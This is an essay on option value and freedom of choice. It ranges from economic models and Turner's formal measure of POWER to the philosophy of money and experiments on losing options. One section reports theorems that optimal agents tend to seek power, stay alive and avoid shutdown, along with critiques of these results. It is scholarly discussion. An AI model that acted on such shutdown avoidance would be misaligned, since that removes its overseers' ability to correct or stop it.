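Kreps assumed that a larger set of options is never worse, which excludes people who sometimes prefer a smaller one. Dekel and colleagues allowed people to prefer commitment in some contingencies, so one person can want to keep certain options and get rid of others. Many savers probably want their money within reach if the boiler fails and out of reach during the sales.

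### Cash in reserve

Money gives its holder many options because it can be exchanged for so many things. The British economist John Hicks used this to explain the appeal of liquid assets, which people can quickly turn into cash. Someone who puts their savings into an asset that is hard to sell is less free to respond to later news. In 1984, Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy made the idea exact. They ranked positions by how many others a person could move to from each at a given cost, and linked the demand for flexible positions to how much people expect to learn before their next choice.

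A firm's cash can be worth keeping even when a profitable use for it is available. Fisher discusses a model by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck in which a firm can build a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 and the interest rate is 10%. A widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50, with equal chances. Building now brings in 100 this year and later income worth 1,000 on average, so the firm makes an average of 100 after costs.

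If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has gone up. The factory is then worth 1,650, for a profit of 650. The chance of a price rise is one half, so the average profit is 325, or about 295 in today's money. Waiting is worth almost three times as much as building now, and the difference of about 195 is the value of being able to postpone. Fisher proved that this calculation and the one for the dam have the same form. In both, waiting has value only because the decision maker will learn something in the meantime.

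A household can value its savings in much the same way. Suppose that 1,000 spent today would bring enjoyment worth 1,100, and the same money spent in a year's time would bring 1,000. There is one chance in ten that the boiler will fail during the year, and having the money ready would then be worth 3,000, because it would spare the family weeks without heating. The reserve is worth

0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,200

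The household should keep the money, even though the boiler will be fine nine times out of ten. A second 1,000 would be needed for repairs only if two things broke in the same year. If the chance of that is one in a hundred, the second 1,000 is worth only 1,020 in reserve, and the household should spend it now. A thief who took the first 1,000 would cost the household 1,200 in January, but only 1,000 in December if the boiler was still working.

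People make this choice repeatedly. In *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, Krishna and Sadowski adapted Kreps's approach to a person who must decide how much to save while uncertain about their taste for immediate consumption. Earlier versions of the theory could not handle this problem, because what a saver keeps for next year is partly the chance to save again. Krishna and Sadowski used Bellman equations, which value a position by what it brings now plus the value of the position that follows.

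On this account, money that its owner never spends may still have been worth having, since the owner would have spent it if things had gone differently. The no-coulds rule allows for this, as it does for a hike that depends on the weather. Money that its owner would not spend, lend or give away in any circumstances is worth nothing to them as a means, however much it could buy. If they still mind losing it, they must value it for itself.

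### Averaging over goals

The family with the old boiler has some idea of what it might need money for. Turner's claim that cash has objective impact was more general, and he and several co-authors later developed a measure that fits it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and write their formal version of it in capitals:

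POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals R, of V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)

Here s is the agent's present state and γ is the discount factor. Each goal R assigns a reward to every state, and a probability distribution, D, determines the weight of each goal in the average. V*_R is the optimal value when R is the goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot control which state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

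Turner gives a simple example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, models an environment in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.) An agent chooses to eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, then repeats that choice forever. The reward for each is a random number between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average, so the agent's POWER is 3/4 with three choices, 2/3 with two and 1/2 with one.

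Removing one of n equal choices lowers POWER by 1/(n(n + 1)). The drop is 1/6 when n is 2, 1/12 when n is 3, and about 1/10,000 when n is 100. Losing an option therefore matters much more to an agent that has few.

This calculation has the same form as Kreps's formula, with goals in place of tastes, but the two differ in who is uncertain. Kreps's diner does not know what they will want, whereas the agent in the definition of POWER pursues its goal perfectly, and whoever is assessing its position does not know which goal that is.

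POWER also helps to explain when money is a resource. Turner notes that money gives us more control because of where we are, and that it would be of little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. He also imagines a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. The clown gained power by stealing the money and gave it up by burning it, so it makes little sense to ask whether he gained power overall.

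### What the theorems show about open options

To see whether agents tend to keep their options open, Turner changes the example so that the agent must first choose between eating candy and waiting. If it waits, it can choose between the chocolate and the hug. An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer either action. An agent that cares mostly about the distant future will wait unless candy is the best of the three, so waiting is optimal for two-thirds of goals.

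Turner and colleagues generalised this result by swapping rewards. If a goal makes candy the best outcome, exchanging the rewards for candy and chocolate produces a goal that makes waiting optimal. Every goal that favours candy has such a partner, so across all the ways of rearranging a goal's rewards, candy is never optimal in more arrangements than waiting. With three different rewards there are six arrangements, and waiting is optimal in four of them. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" goals when, for every goal, it holds in at least half of the arrangements of that goal's rewards.

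In this sense of "most", they proved that if one state offers a copy of every worthwhile future available from another state, it has at least as much POWER under most distributions of goals. They also gave conditions under which keeping more options open is optimal for most goals. For example, when an agent moves through a room with a vase, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase straight away, because breaking it removes options.

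Another theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. These agents tend to end up in larger sets of final outcomes. In the video game Pac-Man, this means staying alive, because a player that dies is stuck with one "game over" screen, while one that survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most goals therefore favour survival, even though most are nothing like the game's usual score. The same argument implies that these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

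Such agents do not necessarily hoard options forever. Turner compares them to consumers, who gain money in order to spend it. The action that brings more POWER is also not always the better one. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals and is a detour for the rest.

The result also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only possible goal were to reach the "game over" screen, that screen would have the highest POWER. Anyone who uses POWER to measure the loss of an option must therefore decide which goals to count and how heavily to weight them. In Turner's example, losing the candy lowers the average by 1/12, but an agent whose goal is to hug a friend loses nothing, and one that wants only candy loses everything.

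### Options that an agent cannot find

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER has the same difficulty with lottery tickets, because its formula contains V*. They therefore define a second version, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows about.

They illustrate it with an agent at a fork. The left branch leads to two final states, both easy to reach. The right branch leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action hidden among an astronomical number of others. The right branch has more POWER by the original definition, but an agent that hasn't found the hidden actions is better off on the left, where it can choose between two outcomes instead of having only one.

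If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent at the fork that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 in the second sense. Its POWER rises to 3/4 when it has learned to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five. The agent gains power by learning, although its environment has not changed.

This second version is an average of on-policy values, so the two counts disagree again. Suppose somebody blocks the hidden actions before the agent has found them. The original POWER at the fork falls from 5/6 to 3/4, while the second version stays at 3/4. The second version better describes what the agent can do today, but it leaves out the chance that the agent would have found the hidden actions later, which is the kind of option value that the dam destroys.

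### The limits of the theorems

Turner and colleagues proved their main results for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They caution that many real tasks are only partly observable, that trained agents are rarely optimal, and that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. Counting every arrangement of rewards equally is a further simplification, because designers usually try to specify a good goal, which makes some arrangements much more likely than others.

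In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the earlier paper's assumption that the agent is optimal. They asked instead whether changing some setting redirects the agent's choice. One of their toy procedures has a setting from 1 to 6, and chooses A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. It has no goal, but five of its six settings lead to B. If B is a larger set of outcomes that an agent can reach only by staying alive, most settings lead to survival. A procedure that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

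In May 2023, Turner added a note to his post about POWER, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that the post was "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The post treats reward as the agent's goal. Turner had come to think this badly unrealistic, because reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming its goal. He considered the 2022 paper's treatment of reward more realistic. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of such theorems, including Turner's, to argue that AI may soon pose an existential threat.

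These criticisms are about predicting what artificial agents will do. They have less force against POWER as a description of what a position offers to someone whose goals are unknown. A person who loses their savings is less able to pursue most goals, whether or not trained agents tend to seek money.

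## Money and freedom of choice as things valued for themselves

The household with the old boiler had reason to keep its savings because it might need them. Suppose a woman who lives alone keeps £20,000 in a biscuit tin and will certainly never use it. If her boiler fails, she will wear another jumper rather than pay for a repair. She won't lend the money or give it away, and nobody will find the tin after she dies. The money is worth nothing as a means, but she would still be distraught if a burglar took it.

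She may be confused about what money is for, or she may value it for itself. Some philosophers think people value freedom in the same way, and want a choice even when they know what they will choose. Option value can't explain why someone would value money or freedom for itself, because neither case involves uncertainty.

### Ends, means and where value comes from

People often use "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental". In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1996) argues that this mixes up two contrasts, one between ends and means and the other between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Langton (2007) explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that, on this proposal, the first contrast is about how we value things. We value something as an end, or as having final value, if we value it for its own sake. The second contrast is about where a thing's value comes from. Intrinsic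 value is the value a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value comes from some other source.

Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, so they don't want it only as a means. Yet nobody would care about coats if people didn't feel the cold. So the coat can be an end even though its value comes from outside it.

Langton accepts the two contrasts but adds to both. Someone may value a wedding ring for the sake of the marriage, rather than for itself or for its effects. And penicillin was useful long before anybody knew it, so instrumental value is also something a thing can have without anyone noticing. How people value a thing can differ from the value it has. A child may love a tattered teddy bear that has no value at all, and Langton's miser is "foolish enough" to value money for its own sake when its value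 is instrumental. By this standard, the woman's distress shows that the money is an end for her, but not that she is right to value it that way.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, gives a reason to think that she is wrong. On one common account, a thing has final value only if its value does not derive from the value of something else. Tucker argues that the coat fails this condition:

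1. If the coat has final value, that is partly because it is useful for keeping out the cold.
2. It is useful in this way only because something else, such as being warm, has value.
3. So the coat's value derives from the value of something else.

He finds the same problem in two other accounts of final value and concludes that such objects have sentimental value instead. Money has a weaker claim to final value than the coat, because the coat is soft. The argument also counts against options having final value. If being able to eat is good only because eating is good, then the ability has no final value, and anyone who values freedom for itself has to find value in it beyond that of the things one is free to do.

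One could reply that people came to prize mink coats because they needed warmth, but no longer prize them for that reason. An old account of the love of money has the same form.

### Money as a part of happiness

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill tried to show that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, and misers were an obvious difficulty. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People want it for what it will buy, but because it helps them satisfy so many wishes, they come to associate it with all of them and to want it for itself. The desire to possess money can then become stronger than the desire to use it, and keep growing as the wishes it might satisfy fade. Mill answered the difficulty by arguing that money has by then become part of the person's happiness, as music or health may be.

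Mill admitted that people desire money for itself. G. E. Moore argued in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that this contradicts the claim that people desire only pleasure. Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so money itself can't be part of it.

Suppose the burglar replaces the notes with perfect forgeries and the woman never finds out. She has lost nothing if she wants only the pleasure of owning money, but if the money itself is part of her end, she has lost all of it, even though she feels exactly as she did before. Mill's remark that money is desired "in and for itself" fits the view that the money is part of her end. But in the same chapter he also says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same, which fits the view that she wants the pleasure.

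Whichever reading is right, Mill's miser is attached to owning the money, not to the option of spending it, and she actually owns it each day. In reinforcement learning terms, each day with the tin brings a reward, so her on-policy value falls when she loses the tin, even though she was never going to spend the money. The reader who questioned Turner asked whether money could be a value in itself without breaking the no-coulds rule, and on Mill's account it can.

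To see whether she also cares about what the money could do, suppose instead that the central bank withdraws her notes and she misses the last day for exchanging them. She still has every note. If she minds, she must have cared that they could buy things, or that other people wanted them, even though she was never going to buy anything.

### The added worth of free choice

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *Philosophy of money*, thought that the ability to buy things had a worth of its own. He held that a sum of money is worth more than anything it can buy:

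value of a sum of money = value of any one thing it could buy + value of being free to choose among all the others

Under the indirect utility rule, the second term is zero. Simmel included it because he thought the holder of money is freer than other people in the market. Workers can rarely move their skill from one trade to another, and merchants are stuck with their stock. The owner of money can easily change what it is used for and when. Fish caught in summer must be eaten that day, and furs bought in summer are no use until winter, but money can be spent now or later. Simmel saw a sign of this advantage in the small extra quantity customers expected when a merchant weighed out goods.

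Much of this is option value, which the woman with the tin doesn't have. Simmel also noted that the advantage disappears when only one particular object will satisfy the buyer. But he described another benefit of wealth that doesn't depend on spending it. Shopkeepers serve the rich more reliably and charge them less, and everyone treats them with more respect, even people who have no hope of profiting from them. Simmel called this the unearned increment of wealth. He wrote that a rich man has influence "not only by what he does but also by what he could do", and noted that the German word for a fortune, *Vermögen*, also means being able to do something.

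The poor get little of this benefit, because rent and food use up their money and nobody who deals with them imagines that it might go elsewhere. Simmel argued that as income rises, each further unit of money brings more of the benefit, until the increase stops at a fairly high level.

The woman's hoard would earn her deference only if people knew about the tin and believed she might spend what was in it. If the whole town knew for certain that she never would, the grocer would have no reason to flatter her for her money. She can be certain that she will never spend it while he remains unsure, and she benefits from his uncertainty. This benefit is instrumental, and the on-policy count includes it because the grocer really does treat her better.

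Simmel agreed with Mill that money can become an end in itself. He compared misers to collectors who lock their treasures away and guard them jealously but don't enjoy them. He thought ordinary selfishness described such people poorly, because they value ownership itself. Landowners, he thought, had often felt the same about land.

### Money as freedom from interference

For the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, money is valuable because it gives its owner freedom, whether or not the owner wants to use that freedom. His target was an argument that he found on the political right:

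1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, but a lack of means does not.
2. To lack money is to lack means, not to be exposed to interference.
3. So poverty is not a lack of freedom.

With the further premise that a government's main task is to protect freedom, it follows that relieving poverty is not part of that task. Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls both rejected this last conclusion, but Cohen complained that they had accepted the first three steps by holding that poverty reduces the worth of people's freedom without reducing the freedom itself.

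Cohen did not dispute the first step but rejected the second. He argued that a distribution of property is a distribution of rights to interfere. If you own something and I don't, I can expect you or the police to stop me from using it unless I pay. Suppose a woman is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to walk onto the train, but the staff will stop her or throw her off. Staff will also stop someone who tries to leave the department store Selfridges with a sweater and no receipt. Money prevents this interference, so it provides freedom in the sense that the right prefers.

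He reinforced this by imagining a society without money, in which the state owns everything and issues tickets that list what each person may do. A ticket might let its holder either go to the opera and walk across a certain field, or plough a piece of land and keep the crop. A person with fewer tickets is less free. A sum of money works almost like one of these tickets, since it lets its owner choose any combination of things they can afford. Someone who swaps ten one-pound coins for a ten-pound note has a different object but the same money, because they can still buy the same combinations of things.

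The comparison isn't exact, because Selfridges may refuse to sell the sweater or decide to give it away, so money is not always enough to get it and not always necessary. Cohen replied that shops seldom do either. The chance that a train company will offer the poor woman a free ride is too small to make her free to go.

The burglary of the biscuit tin clearly reduces the owner's freedom under Cohen's definition. Before it, she was free to go to Glasgow. Afterwards, the station staff would turn her away because she couldn't pay the fare. She was never going to visit the station, but his definition covers interference that a person would meet if they tried. The forgeries and the withdrawn notes have the same effect, whether or not she knows about them, and in each case her loss consists entirely of things she could have done.

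A loss of freedom in this sense is not the same as a fall in V*, because V* depends on the best thing an agent can do, while Cohen's tickets list everything that other people would let them do. Cohen allows, for the sake of argument, that a paralysed man is free to cross a square if nobody would stop him. So the man's freedom can grow without any improvement in the best he can achieve. Cohen described his argument as purely conceptual, so it shows that the woman has lost some freedom, but not how much she should mind.

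### Why a rejected option might matter

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued for the importance of untaken options by contrasting fasting with starving. Somebody on a religious fast may eat as little as a famine victim and be just as thin. Sen's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To fast is to go without food when one could eat.
2. So if the option of eating disappears, a person who was fasting is now merely going without food, even if they would not have eaten anyway.
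3. It can matter to a person's life which of these they are doing.
4. So an option can matter to someone who would never take it.

The third premise is the most open to question. It is plausible for a hunger striker, whose protest depends on having food to refuse, but less so for someone who skips breakfast because they aren't hungry. The woman in the jumper falls somewhere between them. Her house is equally cold before and after the burglary, but she goes from being frugal to being poor. If she takes pride in her frugality, the burglar has also taken away that source of pride.

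Economists can represent such cases with preferences that cover both an item and the set from which the person chooses it, as *Extended preferences and freedom of choice* proposes. Going without food when a meal is available is then a different outcome from going without food when there is none, and a person can prefer one to the other.

Thomas Hurka's "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) reaches a similar conclusion from the value of agency, by which he means a person's power to determine facts about the world. Someone who chooses one of ten options makes it true that they do it and that they don't do the other nine, so they determine more than someone who had only that one option. If it is good to determine more of what happens in one's life, then rejected options add to the value of the choice. An obvious objection is that choosing among 40 brands of detergent would then be a major exercise of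 agency. Hurka's argument is stronger when the person knows what they are rejecting and it is something important, such as a career or a marriage.

Both arguments count an untaken option by changing the description of what a person actually does. An on-policy value can include actions described this way, because fasting and turning down a marriage are real events in someone's life. If designers give "stays at home" the same reward whether or not the door is locked, neither V^π nor V* will reflect the difference, but that is a flaw in the reward rather than in counting what people do.

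Ian Carter argued in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that the worth of the specific things a person is free to do does not fully explain why it is good to be free. One reason is that people don't know which options will turn out to matter, so they want plenty of them. This reason doesn't apply to our hoarder, because by stipulation nothing will turn out to matter. Carter also considered that freedom in general might be good for its own sake, or an essential part of some other good, as having a range of choices may be part of being autonomous. This might answer the threat from Tucker's argument, since the value of having a lot of freedom need not derive from the value of each option. But it makes the loss of a single option hard to assess, because if freedom matters as a total, the option of the trip to Glasgow matters only as a small part of it.

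Berlin offered a more general reason for counting options that people don't want. He had once described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires, but later rejected that definition. In words that Cohen quotes, he came to define it as "the absence of obstacles to possible choices and activities". Philip Pettit later set out the reasoning as a reduction to absurdity:

1. Suppose that people are free as long as nobody obstructs the option they prefer.
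2. A prisoner who wants to leave is then unfree.
3. If he manages to make himself want to stay, nobody is obstructing what he prefers, so he becomes free.
4. But a prisoner can't free himself just by changing his wishes.
5. So freedom must also depend on options that people do not prefer.

Someone could deny the fourth step and say, like some of the Stoics, that a prisoner who truly wants to stay has all the freedom worth having. Most people find that hard to accept, and it implies that jailers could free their prisoners by persuading them to like their cells. An on-policy count has the same weakness. Locking the door of a man who no longer wants to go out does not change his V^π, and if staying in is now best by his own standards, it does not change his V* either.

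But the argument is about how free the contented prisoner is, not how well off he is. Someone could agree that he is unfree and still ask why he should care. To answer, one has to return to the arguments of Sen, Hurka or Carter, or say that his contentment is itself part of the damage.

### Counting options

If unwanted options add to freedom, we can't measure freedom by people's preferences alone. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a rule for ranking sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. They showed that counting the options is the only such rule that satisfies three plausible conditions.

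In *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, Gekker and Piggins (2009) use menus to explain the conditions. All menus with a single dish offer the same amount of choice, namely none. A menu with two dishes offers more choice than a menu with only one of them. Adding the same dish to two menus that both lack it doesn't change their ranking.

Ranking menus by the number of dishes follows in a few steps. Steak alone ties with lamb alone. Adding salad to both preserves the tie, so steak with salad ties with lamb with salad. Repeating this with other dishes shows that all two-dish menus tie. Steak with salad beats steak alone, so any two dishes beat any one. Adding risotto to both steak with salad and steak alone preserves their order, so steak, salad and risotto beat steak and risotto. Three dishes therefore beat two, and the same step works for longer menus.

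Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the rule naive. Under the rule, a steak-lover has more freedom with a menu of monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad than with steak alone. That is reasonable, but four dishes they found disgusting would give them just as much freedom as those four. For the sad person with three options for the evening, losing the option to text an ex reduces freedom as much as losing the option to work. Sen objected mainly that the conditions leave out what people have reason to want. He denied, for example, that all single-item menus are equal, since being made to do what one would have chosen anyway is not as bad as being made to do something dreadful.

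The count also depends on how finely we divide the options. Netflix is one option, or several thousand if we list every film. Money makes this problem worse. Suppose a shop sells ten different items at £1 each, with one of each in stock. A customer with £3 can choose among 176 combinations, including buying nothing, and a customer with £4 can choose among 386. By the counting rule, losing the fourth pound removes more than half of the customer's freedom, even if they wanted only one item.

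As a compromise, some economists compare the best options in each set first, and count how many best options each set has only if there is a tie. This gives a sensible answer in the case of the meetup and the bike ride. Losing the ride is a loss if the two are equally attractive, because the person had two best options and now has one, but it is no loss if the meetup is better. However, under this rule no amount of freedom can outweigh the slightest improvement in the best option, and fasting again looks the same as starving, because a meal the person ranks below fasting doesn't count.

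Ranking sets of options by how much freedom they give is different from ranking them by how good they are to have. Gekker and Piggins imagine a diner who has never tasted monkfish. A diner who chooses the dish can ignore the monkfish, but if the dish is picked at random, with unknown probabilities, adding monkfish to the menu might make a cautious diner worse off. They show that three conditions they propose lead to an extreme rule, which ranks menus only by how few unfamiliar dishes they contain.

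### Doubts about unused alternatives

In his 1982 essay "Is More Choice Better Than Less?", Gerald Dworkin argued that more choice is often not better. Choosing takes time, and so does learning about the options. People who can choose are also responsible for the result, and others may blame them for it or pressure them beforehand. For example, a robber has reason to threaten a cashier only if the cashier can open the safe. Dworkin also argued that even if some choice is good, it does not follow that more is always better. He suspected that what people value for itself is being recognized as capable of making choices, and a person can have that recognition without being given ever more options.

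Defenders of freedom can accept nearly all of this. An option can have drawbacks and still have value, though the drawbacks may outweigh the value. But Dworkin's distinction between some choice and more choice counts against any measure that treats every lost option as an equal loss.

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to talk to. He wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke held that he stays voluntarily, although he could not have left. The man doesn't know that the door is locked, and he would choose and do the same if it were open, so it is unclear how the lock has affected him.

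Harry Frankfurt used a similar case in 1969 to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and can and will make him do it if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black's power to intervene played no part in what he did.

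Some philosophers defend the principle by saying that Jones still had a small alternative, because he could have begun to decide differently and so forced Black to intervene. Others ask how Black can know in time what Jones is going to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that Jones's choice was already determined, which is part of the dispute. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones might still have done otherwise.

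A simpler reply about the value of options is that Locke and Frankfurt were asking whether an action was voluntary and whether a person was responsible for it, not what the person had lost. Locke said that the man in the room is not free to leave, and used the case to distinguish being free from acting willingly. If the man later learned about the lock, he might well be angry while still recognizing that he had been happy to stay.

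Cases of this kind still cause trouble for Sen. Suppose a hunger striker believes the guards would bring her a meal if she asked, but the kitchen is empty. By Sen's first premise, she isn't fasting. Yet she makes the effort of refusing food every day, and her protest seems as admirable as it would if the kitchen were full. Her belief that she has the option seems to account for most of what is admirable. One could insist that she would want her sacrifice to be real, not just seem real, much as the woman with the tin wants real banknotes. But I don't see how to refute someone who lacks that wish, and an account of felt impact such as Turner's doesn't require us to, because it makes felt impact depend on belief.

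### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose a person would enjoy the meetup and the bike ride equally, at 10 each, and values the freedom to choose between them, for itself, at 2. With both plans open, the evening is worth 12 to her. If the meetup is cancelled, the evening is worth 10. By either count, her attainable utility has fallen by 2, because she had and enjoyed the freedom to choose.

Now suppose that an impact measure adds a separate penalty of 2 for the lost option, on the grounds that options matter. The measure then counts the loss as 4, when she would put it at 2. This mistake can change what a machine does. Suppose a program can book the ride tonight, which rules out the meetup but saves her a fee worth 3. By her own reckoning, she gains 1 from the booking. With the extra penalty, the result is −1, so the program does not book the ride.

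Option value can be double-counted in the same way. When the landslide closed the trail, the value of the hiker's day fell from 8 to 6. That loss of 2 was the value of being able to wait for the weather, so subtracting more for lost flexibility would count it twice. Simmel's formula could lead to a similar error if someone calculates the value of what money can buy by averaging over everything its owner might later want, and then adds a bonus for free choice.

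Turner divides impact into two parts that add up to a single total, so the division itself does not double count. If losing some cash lowers a person's attainable utility by 8, and 5 of that is a loss almost any agent in her place would suffer, then the objective impact is 5 and the value impact is the remaining 3. Adding the 5 to the full 8 would count it twice.

A result from the economics of freedom raises the same difficulty. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion to rank sets of options by freedom and use preferences as a supplement. The combined ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C) only if people's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom, in which case a separate measure of freedom adds little.

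A separate term is justified when the utility leaves something out. Designers usually infer what people want from what they do, but someone who would go on the ride in any case behaves the same way whether or not the meetup is open, so they can't infer the 2 from what she does that evening. She might pay to keep the meetup available, but as with Kreps's diner, that could also mean she was unsure what she would want. Designers could ask her how much would make up for the cancellation. If she says 2 and receives it, she is back where she started by her own account. If a measure still shows a loss, it is counting the option either twice or for someone other than her.

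## How people react when an option is taken away

If the no-coulds rule is right about feelings, someone who is sure they would never use an option should feel nothing when it disappears. A person who minds is a counterexample, unless one of two explanations applies. They may have been less sure than they seemed, so the loss slightly lowered their forecast of how well they would do. Or they may have valued having the choice for its own sake, so the loss took away something they already enjoyed.

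Experimenters rarely test directly how people react to losing an option. Most observe what people will do or pay to keep one, which is only indirect evidence of how they would feel without it.

### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, used a computer game with three doors. Players click on a door to enter a room, and each further click in the room pays a few cents. The amount varies at random around an average unknown to the players. Moving to another room uses up a click and pays nothing. In one version, all the doors stay open. In the other, a door shrinks with every click the player makes elsewhere and disappears for good after 15, but a single click on it before then restores its full size.

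In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. Every room paid 3 cents a click on average, so the most profitable plan was to choose a room and stay there. Players whose doors were permanent switched rooms 7.5 times on average, which cost them 8% of what they could have earned. Players whose doors could vanish switched 16.7 times on average, which cost them 14%.

This doesn't yet contradict the rule, because the players didn't know that the rooms were equally good, so a spare door could have had option value for them. In a second experiment, with 105 people, Shin and Ariely told some players that the three rooms had the same average payoff and gave others a full round of unpaid practice. Both groups switched less than players who got neither, but the threat of losing a door increased switching by a similar amount in all three groups. Each of the six conditions had fewer than 20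 people, however, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in that increase.

Players learned almost nothing from some of their switches. They would enter another room, click once and go straight back, using three clicks to see one payment. Such visits were rare, but they were about five times as common when doors could vanish.

In a third experiment, Shin and Ariely charged some players an extra 3 cents for each switch, since players might have overlooked the cost of a wasted click. The threat still had a large effect. They say the charge doubled the cost of switching, but their list of payments gives an average of 10 cents a click in this experiment, so the cost rose by only about a third.

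The fourth experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the rule. Some of its 91 players could bring back a vanished door by pressing a button, which cost 0, 6 or 30 cents. When the button was free, a vanished door was as easy to enter as one that had never shrunk, yet players still switched rooms 10.4 times on average. Players with permanent doors switched 6.1 times, and players whose doors vanished for good switched 12.8 times.

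Shin and Ariely conclude that a dislike of seeing options disappear matters more in their game than a wish for flexibility, which the button already guaranteed. If they are right, the result is a problem for both ways of counting impact. When a door that a player can restore for free vanishes, neither what the player would do nor what the player could do changes, so neither V^π nor V* falls. Players still paid to keep doors from vanishing.

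That looks like a mistake, though perhaps an understandable one. Friendships and job offers lost through neglect are seldom easy to recover, and players may have brought habits from ordinary life into the game. The evidence is thin, since each of the five conditions had only about 18 people.

### Doors that people let go

Later researchers found the same basic effect but were less inclined to call it irrational. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms gave the same average reward, players whose doors could vanish typically kept four to six of them to the end. When some rooms gave five times as much as others, they kept only one to three. People let options go once they can see the options are poor, as the no-coulds rule would lead us to expect. They have more trouble letting go when the options look alike and they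 can't rule out needing any of them.

Players' expectations about future payoffs also matter. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, turned the rooms into casinos with slot machines and recruited 63 students. They told the students that the machines in one casino paid less the longer someone stayed with them, those in another paid more, and those in a third were stable, but none of the machines actually changed with use. In the supposedly stable casino, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was much larger in the casino where students expected the machines to run down.

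This makes sense, because someone who expects their current room to get worse also expects to need another one. But the threat also increased switching when students expected a machine to improve with use. Neth and colleagues suggest that such switching could still be sensible outside the laboratory, where a good option is rarely guaranteed to stay good.

*Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) is the largest of these studies, with 700 people recruited online. They had 50 clicks to divide among six options, and in some conditions the average payments drifted during the game. Where options could vanish, a counter beside each showed how many clicks it had left.

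Navarro and colleagues compared the players with a computer model that estimates what each option pays and chooses an option more often the more likely it is to be the best. When options were permanent, the model predicted people's success at finding good options very closely. When options could vanish, people typically finished with three or four of them, while the model finished with only one or two. People also made worse choices when options could vanish. When payments did not drift, they chose one of the two best options 82% of the time by the end, compared with at least 93% when all the options were permanent.

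The model uses the same rules whether or not options can vanish, so it gives no weight to keeping one for later and is an imperfect standard of good sense. A player who looked ahead might reasonably keep more options. Navarro and colleagues add that people may know they are poor at planning and keep spare options as a hedge. If so, the players are uncertain about their own future choices, and the no-coulds rule can accommodate their behaviour. Players kept fewer options in their second and third games, which suggests some of the initial caution came from inexperience.

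Compared with the model, people increasingly favoured options as their counters ran down, even while the counters were still high. This is harder to explain as a hedge, because an option with 11 clicks left is in no more immediate danger than one with 15. A player could visit all the others twice and still get back in time. People seem to have treated a known deadline as a growing risk.

### When choosing feels like losing

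In everyday life, people lose options more often by choosing another than by neglecting them, as players do in the door games. *Option Attachment* (Carmon, Wertenbroch and Zeelenberg, 2003) argues that people who think hard about several options begin to feel as if they already own them all, so choosing one feels like losing the rest. After long deliberation, one of the three researchers bought a sporty car instead of a comfortable one and immediately found the comfortable one more appealing.

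Their first experiments used imaginary cases. In one, two women each choose ice cream over chocolate cake, but only one has had both desserts in front of her during the meal. Participants thought this woman would feel worse about giving up the cake, by about 2.3 points on a ten-point scale. This shows what people believe about others' feelings, and those beliefs could be wrong.

Carmon and colleagues therefore also studied real choices. They asked 88 business students to list four music CDs they wanted, then offered them either the third or the fourth on the list. Half chose between the two, and the other half were to receive one at random. Within each half, some students first considered what they liked about each CD. All of them then said how much they would pay for the CD they had turned down or, if they had not chosen, for their fourth-ranked CD.

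| | Chose a CD | Did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the appeal of each | €17.31 | €11.72 |
| Did not | €11.68 | €11.96 |

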